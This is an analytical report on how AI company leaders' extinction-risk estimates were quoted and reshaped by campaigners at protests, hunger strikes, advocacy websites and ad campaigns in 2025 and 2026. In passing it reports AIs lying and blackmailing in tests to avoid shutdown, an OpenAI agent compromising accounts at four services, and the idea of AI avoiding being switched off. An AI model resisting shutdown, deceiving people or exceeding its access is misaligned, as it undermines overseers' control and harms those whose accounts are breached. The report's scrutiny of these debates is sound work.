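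Lovely's most telling example is a private meeting in 2014, to which Zuckerberg reportedly invited Musk to talk him out of such warnings because he feared the impression they would make on lawmakers. We would expect this if the warnings are a liability. Lovely adds that Altman became more cheerful in public as OpenAI approached profitability. He also cites an employee of one leading lab who had discussed the worry privately with the people concerned and thought it was usually genuine.

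This evidence is good, but it comes mostly from companies in a different position. Microsoft and Meta had huge businesses that regulators could damage. OpenAI and Anthropic were young and had to convince investors and recruits that their work would change everything, so a message that would have hurt Microsoft could have helped them. Altman's change of tone also fits a cynical reading, in which he talked up the danger while raising money for a lab devoted to safety and stopped when customers mattered more.

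A court dispute is better evidence of how OpenAI now views such talk. Musk had sued the company, accusing Altman of breaking a promise to keep it a nonprofit. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, was to testify as an expert. OpenAI's lawyers tried to exclude his testimony as "dystopian", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a doomer in court*, although he and Altman had signed the same statement on extinction in 2023. OpenAI would have had less reason to keep the subject from a jury if it believed the subject made it look good.

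Some quotations are stronger evidence than others. Altman's blog post of February 2015 and Amodei's remark of 2017 deserve more weight than anything said in the months before a share sale, because neither man yet had an AI company of his own to promote. Reassurances from executives like Nadella and Huang need the same discount, since they also had an interest in what they said. A campaigner who mainly wants evidence would do better to quote someone like Hinton, who has left Google.

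### Building what they warn about

The inconsistency argument concludes either that the executives don't believe the odds they give, or that they believe them and are acting wrongly. Campaigners who also cite those odds as evidence can only draw the second conclusion, because insincere odds aren't a real admission.

AI executives usually defend their work by saying that staying out would leave the field to less careful builders. Russell, who opposes what they are doing, has reported this view with some sympathy. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025), he recalls an unnamed chief executive describing an arms race that no single company could leave and only governments could end. The executive expected governments to act only after a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". Russell told AFP in February 2026 that he believed the head of every main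 AI company "wants to disarm" but couldn't do so alone, because investors would fire anyone who tried (Courthouse News, *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*). *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) adds the fear that competitors would quickly take the company's place.

The threat of dismissal explains why an executive carries on, but it is a weak excuse, because the risk of losing a job doesn't usually make it acceptable to do something wrong. The point about competitors is more serious. A December 2025 report by the RAND think tank, described in eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case*, modelled the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had stopped. RAND found that the incentives favour acceleration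 until the racers can coordinate, based on a shared understanding of the risks. The way out of a prisoner's dilemma is an agreement, so an executive who relies on this defence should be working hard to get one.

The defence also works only if somebody else would build the technology anyway, the company is more careful than its rivals, and its joining doesn't speed up the race. The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company builds superintelligence first and 10% if a careful one does. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20%. If it joins and has a one-in-three chance of winning, the risk falls to about 17%. But if the extra competitor makes everyone hurry, and this adds five percentage points to the risk whichever company wins, the total is about 22%, which is higher than if the careful company had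 stayed out.

Even a careful company that wins the race needs time to take precautions. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers a developer that uses its lead to pause and take extra precautions. He finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he judges that nobody can tell who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. An executive who defends building on grounds of safety is therefore counting on achieving a great deal in those months, or on persuading rivals to stop too.

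None of this directly affects the risk that superintelligence would kill people. If an engineer condemns a bridge and then drives across it every morning, her driving doesn't change the bridge's strength, but it does suggest that she doubts her own report. Similarly, an executive's conduct is some evidence of what he believes, and it may help the public judge how far to trust him with a dangerous technology. The Decoder calls OpenAI's hypocrisy over Russell "hard to miss", which is a fair criticism of the company.

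### Nobody asked the public

For years Russell has compared AI development to Russian roulette, and this has made him the best-known advocate of the consent argument. At an April 2024 media event of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, he objected to private companies playing "Russian roulette with the entire human race for private gain", according to ITU's *Moving AI governance from principles to practice*. In February 2026 he told AFP that for governments to let companies do this was "a total dereliction of duty". He asked Whitworth who had given those who want AI built as fast as possible the right to make humanity extinct "without asking us".

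Russian roulette with one bullet in a six-chamber revolver carries a 17% chance of death, which falls within Amodei's range of 10% to 25%. But the comparison gets its moral force from Russell's complaint that the companies are pointing the gun at everyone else, whereas a player normally points it at his own head.

A rule that nobody may endanger others without their agreement would forbid almost everything if taken literally. Airlines, for example, expose people on the ground to a small risk without asking each of them. In practice, governments give permission on the public's behalf by setting and enforcing limits. In NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*, Russell appeals to governments to do this for AI and "set acceptable levels of risk" for each kind of consequence.

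If a government can give permission, the consent argument is easier to answer than it sounds in the slogan. A parliament that debated the question and voted to let the companies continue would largely answer it, even if the odds were terrible. But that parliament could consent only for its own citizens. An AI that killed everyone would also kill people in countries that had no say, which is one reason so many of the campaigns ask for a treaty.

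Bostrom's paper raises a less obvious objection, which is that a long pause would also impose a risk of death on people without their consent. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and he argues that superintelligence might prevent many such deaths in future. The old and the sick have the most to gain from building it soon, and a pause would bind them whether or not they agreed to it. Most people would reply that killing someone is worse than failing to invent a cure in time, and that only killing requires the victim's permission. The objection does show that a pause has victims too, and that they would deserve a vote in any decision about it.

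### Odds that no other industry may run

The intolerable-risk argument usually draws a comparison, such as the one with a Boeing aircraft. Axios extended the comparison to drugs and nuclear reactors. In ITU's *AI Governance Day*, Russell cited the same three industries and argued that AI needs equally rigorous safety standards. He also went further than most campaigners by proposing a limit.

Russell derives his limit on extinction risk from nuclear power. If society accepts a one-in-ten-million chance of a meltdown per year, he told Whitworth, then an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The starting point is uncertain, since Koch, in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, gives the accepted meltdown risk as one in a million a year. The step from meltdown to extinction is also a judgement, not a calculation. Measured by deaths,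 his limit is generous to the companies. Extinction would kill about 800,000 times as many people as a hypothetical meltdown that killed 10,000, but his limit is only ten to a hundred times stricter.

An executive's odds must be converted to a yearly risk before they can be compared with a yearly limit. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years means a 90% chance of surviving all ten. If the risk is the same every year, the yearly chance of survival is the tenth root of 0.9, or about 0.9895, so the yearly risk is about 1.05%. That is roughly a million times Russell's looser limit of one in 100 million (0.000001%) a year. The example is close to the estimate that Anthropic's Evan Hubinger gave.

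Russell concluded in the interview with Whitworth that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". The upper figure matches a 10% risk over ten years, and the lower figure matches 10% over a century. Musk's answer to Senator Cruz can also be converted to an annual risk, because he gave a period. His odds of 10% to 20% within five to ten years equal about 1% to 4.4% a year.

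Amodei's 25% can't be converted, because he didn't say how long it covers. The result depends almost entirely on the period a reader supplies.

| Period assumed for the 25% | Annualised risk | Multiple of one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5.6% | 5.6 million |
| 10 years | 2.8% | 2.8 million |
| 30 years | 0.95% | 950,000 |
| 100 years | 0.29% | 290,000 |

The first figure is nearly twenty times the last, and Amodei's words give no reason to prefer one over another. Russell's limit is for extinction, and Amodei's 25% covers more than that, so the figures can't be compared directly with the limit, even though every row exceeds it and the 25% would have to cover some 29 million years to meet it.

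An annual rate may also be the wrong way to describe the danger. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, separates risks that recur every year, such as an asteroid strike, from risks attached to a single event, such as the creation of a new kind of AI. If the danger comes from switching on the first superintelligence, the risk is close to zero in the years before and very large on the day. A steady 1% a year would be too high for those years and too low for that day. The rate is useful for comparing AI with reactors, but not for estimating how dangerous next year will be.

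Bostrom rejects the comparison with reactors and revolvers, and cites Russell's 2024 remark as an example of a misplaced analogy. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient will die without it, so a high chance of dying during surgery may be worth accepting.

Bostrom's simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would give them 1,400 by ending ageing. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, going ahead increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years of life, the same calculation allows a risk of up to a third. Bostrom reaches this conclusion by counting the benefits of superintelligence as well as the risk. Haggstrom points out in *Full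 speed ahead* that Bostrom has not retreated from his earlier view that AI could well cause extinction.

The model shows that a risk can't be judged without considering what might be gained by taking it, but its permissive result depends on what Bostrom leaves out. He counts only people alive now and sets future generations aside. He acknowledges that his earlier work, which included them, found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. The model also adds up years of life without regard to whose they are. He notes that *x* could stand for the share of humanity that dies, and on that reading the sum would justify killing 96% of people today so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. Bostrom says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and many versions of it favour a short pause just before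 the most powerful systems go into full use.

The surgical comparison exposes a flaw in the campaigners' premise. Doctors take risks of one in ten, and worse, with patients who are dying and have agreed to the treatment, but they may not operate on a conscious adult who has refused, however good the odds. Reactors and airliners must meet far stricter limits because they endanger people who gain little from the risk or never chose it. The argument that the risk is intolerable therefore depends on the argument about consent more than it appears to.

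### If the figures are only guesses

In a deposition for Musk's case on 2 December 2025, a lawyer asked Russell whether there was any "scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on AGI extinction risk" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). "That's the right question," Russell replied, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. He couldn't say where the widely quoted estimates came from, and he took the economist Daron Acemoglu's 25% to be a best guess. Asked again, he said it was very difficult, partly because "we don't understand how these systems work".

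The jury didn't hear him speak on the subject. SecurityWeek reports that the judge had warned the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by the dangers of AI, and NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* describes Musk's lawyer protesting in vain that "we all could die".

Russell was less careful about who had given a number. He included Pichai and Hassabis among the experts whose figures are "all in this range", and Whitworth credits Pichai with 10%. But neither Pichai nor Hassabis gave a figure in the remarks campaigners usually quote.

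If the percentages are guesses, that weakens the evidence argument most. An honest guess from an informed person still shows that informed people are worried, which is useful to a listener who had assumed that only cranks were. But the listener can't use it to determine whether the risk is 1% or 25%.

The inconsistency argument holds even if the executives' odds are wrong, because it concerns what they believe. A man who points a gun at a crowd and pulls the trigger, thinking there is a one-in-ten chance that it is loaded, does wrong even if it turns out to be empty. The consent argument holds up almost as well. It requires a non-trivial risk, and a company that tells the public it may endanger everyone can hardly claim that the risk is too small to require their consent.

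The intolerable-risk argument is harder to judge. Russell's limit works out to about one in ten million over ten years, so a guess of 10% for that period would have to be about a million times too high for the true risk to fall within it. Nobody knows whether even that margin is enough, because nobody has a record of successful predictions about the end of the world that would show how wrong such guesses tend to be.

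Russell has another version of the argument that doesn't depend on a reliable percentage. As Koch describes it, developers would have to demonstrate before release that the risk of losing control was below a defined threshold. Russell said in his deposition that people would accept a risk of about one in 100 million a year, and that nothing the chief executives had said gave any reason to think the risk was close to that. By this standard, companies that can offer only guesses haven't shown that their systems are safe, so Hinton's remark that the numbers are wild guesses supports the campaigners.

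Shifting the burden of proof would delay the benefits people expect from the most powerful AI systems, such as cures for diseases. Engineers can estimate a reactor's failure rate from the failure rates of its pumps and valves, but nobody has a comparable method for a machine smarter than its makers. Russell has called for standards that demand mathematical proof that a system will never cross certain lines, such as copying itself without permission. Until somebody can supply such a proof, his rule would effectively ban the most powerful systems. Shifting the burden of proof is still the form of the argument that holds up best given how weak the figures are, but anyone who makes it has to defend the delay.

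## How were the odds used at protests and hunger strikes?

At protests, campaigners often said that the heads of AI companies admit the danger, but they hardly ever gave the executives' numbers. None of the many placards and chants that reporters and photographers recorded at the main actions of 2025 and 2026 included an executive's percentage. The executives' statements appeared instead in interviews, invitations and press releases, usually as a general admission of risk or as a sign that an executive might agree to stop.

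| Date and place | Protesters | Demand | Use of executives' statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 September 2025, Anthropic, San Francisco | Guido Reichstadter | Stop building dangerous AI, work for an international halt, and explain the right to risk lives | Amodei "acknowledges" the risk; the 2023 extinction statement |
| September 2025, Google DeepMind, London | Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet | Halt if the other companies do | None in Trazzi's written appeal |
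| 28 February 2026, London | PauseAI, Pull the Plug and others; 300 to 500 people | Chief executives to support a pause in principle | The 2023 statement; Hassabis's support for a pause |
| 21 March 2026, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race; nearly 200 people | Chief executives to commit to pausing if all the others do | Remarks at Davos about pausing; "the lab CEOs themselves" |
| 11 July 2026, San Francisco | Stop the AI Race; hundreds of people | The same commitment | None on the signs in press photographs |
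| 19 November 2026, Anthropic, San Francisco | Stop AI and others; about 100 people | Stop AI, or ban recursive self-improvement | Anthropic's own warnings of catastrophe |
| From 23 November 2026, Anthropic, San Francisco | Elliot Callender, with a few others for a time | Any one of eight conditions | A product warning close to the one in Anthropic's prospectus |

### Two hunger strikes in September 2025

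Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters on 1 September 2025, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. In 2022 he had fasted for 14 days to demand that the mayor of Miami-Dade County declare a climate emergency. On the first day of the Anthropic strike, he left a letter for Dario Amodei with the lobby security guard. He asked for a meeting about AI's dangers and, TechSpot reports, asked Amodei to stop developing the most advanced AI.

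The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) quotes Reichstadter as saying that Anthropic was building "technology that their CEO acknowledges puts my life at risk", along with the lives of his children and everyone else. He cited Amodei's acknowledgement without giving a number, though he could have quoted the odds of 10% to 25% that Amodei gave in 2023. Amodei gave his 25% figure in Washington on 17 September 2025, while Reichstadter was still fasting outside Amodei's office.

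Citing a number would have added little to Reichstadter's demands. He demanded that Anthropic stop endangering lives and use its resources to halt the global race through international negotiations. He also wanted Amodei to explain why he believed he had the right to risk other people's lives. Futurism's *Defiance AI-o* quotes Reichstadter as saying on the ninth day that if Amodei wouldn't stop, "he owes me an explanation, to my face". This is the consent argument, and it rests only on an admission that the risk is serious, so Amodei couldn't have answered it by lowering his estimate from 25% to 5%.

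Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, began a fast outside Google DeepMind in London a few days after Reichstadter began his, and Denys Sheremet joined him there. Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis to state publicly that DeepMind would halt its most advanced models if the other major companies agreed to do the same. In the written appeals that launched their fasts, Reichstadter and Trazzi both attributed the warnings to "experts" and didn't mention that the executives had given similar warnings.

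Trazzi fainted and stopped his hunger strike on the advice of two doctors. Sheremet continued longer. Reichstadter ended his fast after 30 days, while Anthropic was still developing AI.

Critics complain that executives sacrifice little by issuing their warnings. By contrast, the hunger striker outside Anthropic, which had recently raised about $13 billion, hadn't eaten for a month. Fasting is good evidence that a protester is sincere, but not that the danger is real.

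### London and San Francisco

On 28 February 2026 PauseAI marched through London with Pull the Plug, a new group more concerned with the harm AI already does. They started at OpenAI's office and went on to Meta's and Google's offices, including DeepMind's. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports an estimated 300 people at the peak. Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including a discussion meeting after the march. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen.

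In its invitation, PauseAI demanded that the head of every AI company support a "pause in principle", agreeing to stop if every other developer stopped at the same time and independent auditors checked that they had. PauseAI wrote that Amodei and Sam Altman "should only need a bit more pressure" because they had "already acknowledged the extreme risks". It considered Hassabis already persuaded because he had told the journalist Emily Chang that he would support such a pause.

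The only percentage in the group's press release comes from Stuart Russell rather than an executive. PauseAI (2026) quotes him as saying that most experts put the chance of human extinction between 10% and 50% if companies succeed in building superintelligence. Because that range assumes superintelligence is built, the overall risk may be lower. For example, someone who gives extinction a 20% chance if superintelligence is built, but sees only a 50% chance that anyone will build it, puts the overall risk from it at 10%.

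PauseAI also understated its best evidence. The press release describes the statement the chief executives signed in 2023 as a warning of "a severe risk to humanity", but the statement was about extinction.

Three weeks later, on 21 March, Stop the AI Race marched in San Francisco from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI. Trazzi, who organised the march, counted nearly 200 people, and the event page lists 189 attendees. Campbell reported "dozens" outside Anthropic. At the march, Trazzi told local television that "the lab CEOs themselves" say the risk is real.

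The invitation to the march contains no odds. Stop the AI Race based its case on what the companies had said about stopping, including remarks by Hassabis and Amodei at Davos. It also cited OpenAI's charter, which includes a commitment to stop competing if another lab gets closer to artificial general intelligence, and complained that Anthropic had quietly dropped its commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous.

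These quotations suit the demand better than a percentage would, because an executive who says he can't stop alone has no obvious reason to refuse a promise that applies only when everyone else stops. But such a promise requires almost nothing of him until every rival has made it, and the condition may never be met. Trazzi answered that once all of them had agreed, "we can enforce this". PauseAI's version of the demand at least included auditors.

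Stop the AI Race protested again on 11 July. Hunter (2026) photographed the crowd outside OpenAI and on its way to Anthropic for *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*. The group again demanded a conditional pause, though Sloan records a stricter wording that requires the other labs to "credibly" pause too.

Trazzi adapted the method for another march in San Francisco, from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to City Hall. Amodei and Altman had both called for governments to help set the pace of AI development the previous week, and Trazzi pointed out that Washington had yet to respond. He therefore asked the mayor and the board of supervisors to declare an AI emergency and enforce a pause within the city. Neither executive had asked for those measures, and a company could get around a citywide pause by training its models elsewhere.

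### Arrests on Anthropic's first day of trading

About a hundred people gathered in the rain outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading. AFP's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026) describes the gathering as a protest against the company's race towards more powerful models. By 2:30 that afternoon, police had handcuffed at least four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors. The crowd chanted "Stop AI!" as officers dragged one protester away.

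Some protesters wanted Anthropic and its rivals to ban recursive self-improvement, while others feared a financial bubble, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, gave a speech, and Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, was in the crowd. There was a protest in New York too.

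The press explained the day largely through the company's own warnings. In *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, Pho (2026) wrote that the demonstrators had come to remind the public that Anthropic "had invoked the end of the world" on its way to a lucrative moment. This is close to the charge of doom marketing, which is hard to reconcile with the protesters' own fears. Someone who thinks Anthropic exaggerated the danger to sell shares has less reason to block its doors than someone who believes the warning.

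### Elliot Callender's eight conditions

On 23 November, four days after the arrests, Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside the same building. He had protested against both Anthropic and OpenAI in the preceding months. His main target was recursive self-improvement (RSI). Anthropic had disclosed in its share-sale filing that its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions against RSI (Davis, 2026, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening*).

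According to TechSpot, Callender listed eight conditions and said he would stop if any one of them came true:

- Anthropic puts a warning on every product under the heading "AI might kill everyone".
- Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and spends at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty between two countries.
- Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training.
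- California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt RSI within the United States.
- Callender decides that his time would be better spent on something else, such as ways to improve human cognition.
- Somebody produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions.
- Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
- His health deteriorates past limits he has set for himself.

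Anthropic fully controls only the warning label and the halt with 80% of its money, and the label would cost far less. Callender wanted Anthropic to use the space under the label's heading to explain instrumental convergence, the idea that gathering resources or avoiding being switched off might be useful to AI systems with very different goals. Anthropic would also have to say how long researchers have discussed human extinction, and point users to an incident in which an OpenAI agent compromised accounts at four services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

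Callender was in effect asking Anthropic to give its users a warning it had already given buyers of its shares in its prospectus. Anthropic would find the request hard to refuse on grounds of accuracy, although it could object that the prospectus listed the danger among many others and that a label on every product would make it much more prominent. Unlike a smoker who quits after reading a health warning, a Claude user who cancels his subscription does not lower his own risk from an AI that kills everyone, so the label could help only by changing what people want from their governments.

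Callender also asked Californians to call Governor Gavin Newsom's office and press for a special legislative session on RSI. He was frank about using publicity. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes him as saying, "It would be bad press for Anthropic if I had to go 40+ days". He planned to take the same demand to OpenAI if Anthropic added the warning.

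A second protester, Sky Parker, joined Callender for a planned four-day fast. On Thanksgiving, 26 November, several others sat with Callender around a table laid with empty plates. He was still fasting on 2 December, his tenth day, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026). Anthropic did not immediately respond when Davis asked about the protest, and no outlet had reported a reply to Callender by 2 December.

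### The wording of placards and chants

The London march produced the widest range of slogans. PauseAI handed out orange and black placards with lines such as "If you can't steer, don't race". MIT Technology Review (2026) reported others that read "EXTINCTION=BAD" and "Demis the Menace", a pun on Hassabis's first name and a comic-strip character. One woman, marching with two fellow picture-book makers, had spent six hours on a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything".

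The chants were just as general. Outside Meta's office, the host asked the crowd whether they trusted technology companies to protect their jobs, data and children, and they shouted "no!" each time. Lloyd Evans, who walked with the marchers for *The Spectator*, found himself shouting "To regulate" whenever the leader called out "It's not too late".

After the March protest in San Francisco, Trazzi posted his four favourite signs, which exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’* (2026) reprints:

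- "Your safety plan will fail"
- "Blunt comms on x-risk are good*" ("x-risk" is short for existential risk)
- "Stop the race it's paws-ible"
- "you wouldn't download the torment nexus"

The torment nexus is an internet joke about companies that build what a science-fiction writer warned them against. It comes closest to the argument that uses executives' own words against them, but it contains no quotation. In July, Hunter photographed banners reading "AI IS NOT INEVITABLE" and "PAUSE AI". Callender's November sign, "Stop doing Really Stupid Idea", played on the initials RSI.

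These are all slogans, and none repeats an executive's verbal warning, such as Altman's "lights out for all of us", or gives a percentage. A marcher may have carried a sign that did without anyone recording it. But Trazzi relied on the chief executives' warnings when he spoke to television, and none of the signs he chose to publicise mentions them. Campaign websites, by contrast, often quote the executives' numbers.

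One likely reason is that many marchers had other concerns. In London they talked to Transformer about data centres' water use, lost creative work and the harm that relying on AI tools might do to cognitive development, which have little to do with an executive's odds of catastrophe. Pull the Plug's website also carries an article ridiculing the odds as free publicity for the companies, so a banner with Amodei's percentage would have been out of place beside its members.

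### What a placard leaves out

Each of Trazzi's favourite signs is five or six words long, about as much as a passer-by can read at a glance. In 2023 Amodei said the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation might be 10% to 25%, which is too long for such a sign. A hypothetical six-word sign, "Anthropic's CEO: 25% chance of doom", would drop the lower figure and the "might be", and replace his description with a word that many people take to mean extinction. Passers-by also wouldn't know that he gave no period, and could suppose he meant the next few years.

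The cuts all make the claim stronger. Together they turn a hedged range for a vague event into a single figure for the worst event, and that figure looks like something the speaker has measured. A campaigner who wants to be fair would have to print the full quotation on the leaflet or choose a different one.

Musk's answer to Senator Cruz loses less when shortened. "Musk: 10–20% chance AI annihilates us by 2035" is eight words and includes the event, both figures and the outer limit of his "5 to 10 years". It omits only his "maybe" and the killer robots in Cruz's question. Warnings without numbers are even easier to quote in full. Altman's "Lights out for all of us" is six words, but he was describing the worst case, and a marcher who left that out would make him sound as if he were predicting it.

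Callender's heading, "AI might kill everyone", has neither problem. It names the event in four words, and "might" conveys the uncertainty without implying a precision that nobody has.

### Naming the executives

Some demands make sense only when addressed to a person. Only Amodei could explain why he thought he had the right to take the risk, and only the chief executives could commit to a conditional pause. Naming a person also makes it harder to spread responsibility across "the industry".

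Protesters have drawn criticism when they went beyond quoting the odds and judged executives' character. At one PauseAI protest the crowd chanted "Demis Hassabis, reckless!" and then the same about Amodei. In an online argument about the protest, one critic first recalled protesters calling executives evil. He withdrew that claim but still thought such chants made the cause look ridiculous to onlookers who knew little about it. Others replied that "reckless" was tame for a protest.

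"Reckless" is a more exact word than either side allowed. In criminal law, a reckless person consciously takes a serious and unjustified risk. An executive's own admission is strong evidence of the "consciously" part, and Reichstadter used the same idea when he told Futurism that the companies were "consciously endangering my life". The admission doesn't settle whether the risk is justified. Executives say it is, because less careful rivals would otherwise build advanced AI first. "Reckless" is therefore a fair accusation, but the quotation supports only half of it. An executive's odds are not evidence for "evil", which is a claim about motives.

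Naming people also carries a physical risk. Fortune (2026) reported in April that groups opposed to AI were facing questions after an attack on Altman. Callers had earlier told police that a co-founder of Stop AI was threatening to "murder people" at OpenAI's offices. Holly Elmore of PauseAI said she had expelled Stop AI's two founders from her group because they wanted to commit illegal acts of civil disobedience, which PauseAI rejects. Blocking a door is very different from violence, and a crime by one person wouldn't show that a placard caused it.

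When a campaigner tells the public that a named man is running a 25% risk of killing everyone, an unstable listener could hear a case for self-defence. Campaigners therefore have another reason not to present Amodei's 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" as a chance of extinction. PauseAI used names more safely in its London invitation, where it wrote "one down, two to go" and treated Amodei and Altman as the next people to win over.

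## How were they used in advertisements, websites and open letters?

Executives' odds appear mainly on campaigners' websites. The large advertising campaigns of 2026 appealed to work, children and party loyalty instead. The open letters of October 2025 and November 2026 used the companies' warnings, but the text people signed contained no number. Lack of space does not fully explain the absence of odds, since some billboards had room for an executive's full sentence.

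### ControlAI's route from a warning to a request

ControlAI opens its campaign page with a headline about extinction, which it attributes to "top AI experts". Below that, it proposes prohibiting superintelligence and provides a "Take Action" button, so visitors can respond before reading any evidence.

Further down the page, ControlAI shows the 2023 statement on extinction risk and portraits of three much-cited researchers who signed it. It then introduces Altman, Hassabis and Amodei with the words "and even the CEOs", presenting them as the people a reader would least expect to give this warning. It prints a product name under each man's title, so readers who don't know Amodei learn that he runs the company behind Claude.

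ControlAI then warns that superintelligence could arrive before 2030 and calls for countries to coordinate so that nobody builds it. It presents six supporters, including the former British defence secretary Lord Browne and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. None of them runs any of the companies ControlAI has just named, but one, Steven Adler, worked on OpenAI's safety team for four years. He writes that the leaders of AI companies understand that superintelligence "could literally cause the death of every human on Earth". This is a secondhand account of the leaders' beliefs, and it is blunter than most of what they have said themselves.

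Only a video separates the chief executives' portraits from the call for a ban. A hurried visitor could easily think that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei want superintelligence banned, although they signed only the sentence about making the risk a priority.

The campaign page contains no percentages. ControlAI put Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% in a separate explainer, *Extinction from AI*, which sets executives' fears beside their ambitions. Under Altman's line about the greatest threat to humanity, it prints his description of OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company". It quotes no warning from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, but includes his promise to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing power for superintelligence. ControlAI thus makes the inconsistency argument almost without commentary, because readers see the danger and the plan to build it one after the other.

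The order of the explainer can also mislead readers about timing. Amodei gave no period for his odds, but in the next part, about how much time is left, ControlAI quotes him as expecting AI comparable to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. He was predicting when powerful AI would arrive, not when a catastrophe would happen. A reader who combines the two quotations gets a chance of catastrophe of up to 25% by 2030, which he didn't say.

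ControlAI left the percentage out of a later explainer, *What is AI Extinction Risk?*, which mentions the chief executives as signatories of the 2023 statement. There, ControlAI relies more on the behaviour of existing systems, telling readers that AIs have lied and blackmailed in tests to avoid being shut down. It then says readers can "take action in less than 2 minutes". Readers can no longer mistake the figure for odds of extinction, but the explainer still includes Amodei's prediction about the date.

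By August 2026 the group's main site gave the executives even less prominence. On ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* page, the campaign's political supporters, more than 125 British lawmakers, appear almost directly after the experts' headline. ControlAI tells visitors that these lawmakers joined partly because of "thousands of messages from people like you", and puts a "Contact your representative" link beneath their names. No chief executive appears before that link. The 2023 signatures help show that the danger is real, but a person deciding whether to write to a member of parliament also wants to know whether writing works, and a lawmaker can speak to that better than Altman can.

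### A fake company with a real quotation

Replacement.AI, a parody of an AI start-up, used Altman's words as a joke. Its anonymous creators began posting on X on 25 September 2025 and put up a billboard in New York's Times Square at about the same time. More billboards appeared in San Francisco in October, two of them on one building in the Castro district, according to SFist (2025).

The billboards were about children and artists and didn't mention extinction. One advertised HUMBERT, a chatbot for children that shares its name with the abuser who narrates *Lolita*: "Reads her bedtime stories. Romances her. Deepfakes her." The other thanked artists for donating their life's work to AI and added that their generosity had gone "uncompensated lmao".

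The fake company's website carried the slogan "Humans no longer necessary". It also quoted Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably end the world but there would be great companies in the meantime, placing it where a real start-up would print a customer's praise. Landymore, in *Bystanders Horrified by Slightly-Too-Honest AI Billboard*, found a second genuine quotation on the page for artists, OpenAI's statement to the British government that it would be "impossible to train today's leading AI models without using copyrighted materials".

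Altman's remark suits satire better than it suits ControlAI's list of solemn warnings, because he seems to have been joking and sounds that way in a satirical setting. But visitors can't easily tell that the quotation is real. The site also includes "preparing your body for biofuel sacrifice" and a form for begging for a place in the company's bunker, so someone might reasonably assume the satirists wrote Altman's line too, and wouldn't then treat it as evidence of what he thinks.

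Some people believed the company was real. Gazetteer SF's *So funny we forgot to laugh* describes a Reddit post that took the billboard at face value. The confusion was understandable, because Artisan, a real start-up, had already advertised in San Francisco with the words "Stop Hiring Humans". The confusion also helped the campaign spread. Matt Bernstein, an influencer, posted a photograph of the children's billboard. It went viral, and many of the people who shared it missed the joke.

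The site is full of elaborate jokes, but it ends by asking visitors to write to their representatives about "the issue of unsafe AI development". It provides a partly completed form, and Broke-Ass Stuart, a San Francisco site, reports that a language model helps visitors write the message. The Decoder's *A parody website mocks the hype and dangers* describes the aim as stricter regulation. The creators used a quotation about the end of the world to support a demand that lawmakers could meet with rules on deepfakes or copyright, the subjects of their billboards.

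### What the paid advertisements were about

The largest advertising campaigns had far more money than the satirists appear to have had, and used executives' warnings even less.

| Campaign | Money | Main appeal | Executives' warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement.AI, autumn 2025 | Not disclosed | Children, artists, replacement of workers | Altman's 2015 remark, on the website |
| Protect What's Human, from February 2026 | Up to $8 million | Work, children, human dignity | None in the published scripts |
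| Leading the Future, 2026 midterms | About $52 million paid out by early November | Party loyalty | None in Bellingcat's examples |
| Public First Action, 2026 midterms | About $24 million to three political committees | Party loyalty | None in Bellingcat's examples |
| Do Not Accept, November 2026 | Not disclosed | Extinction, broken promises | The 2023 statement, on the website |

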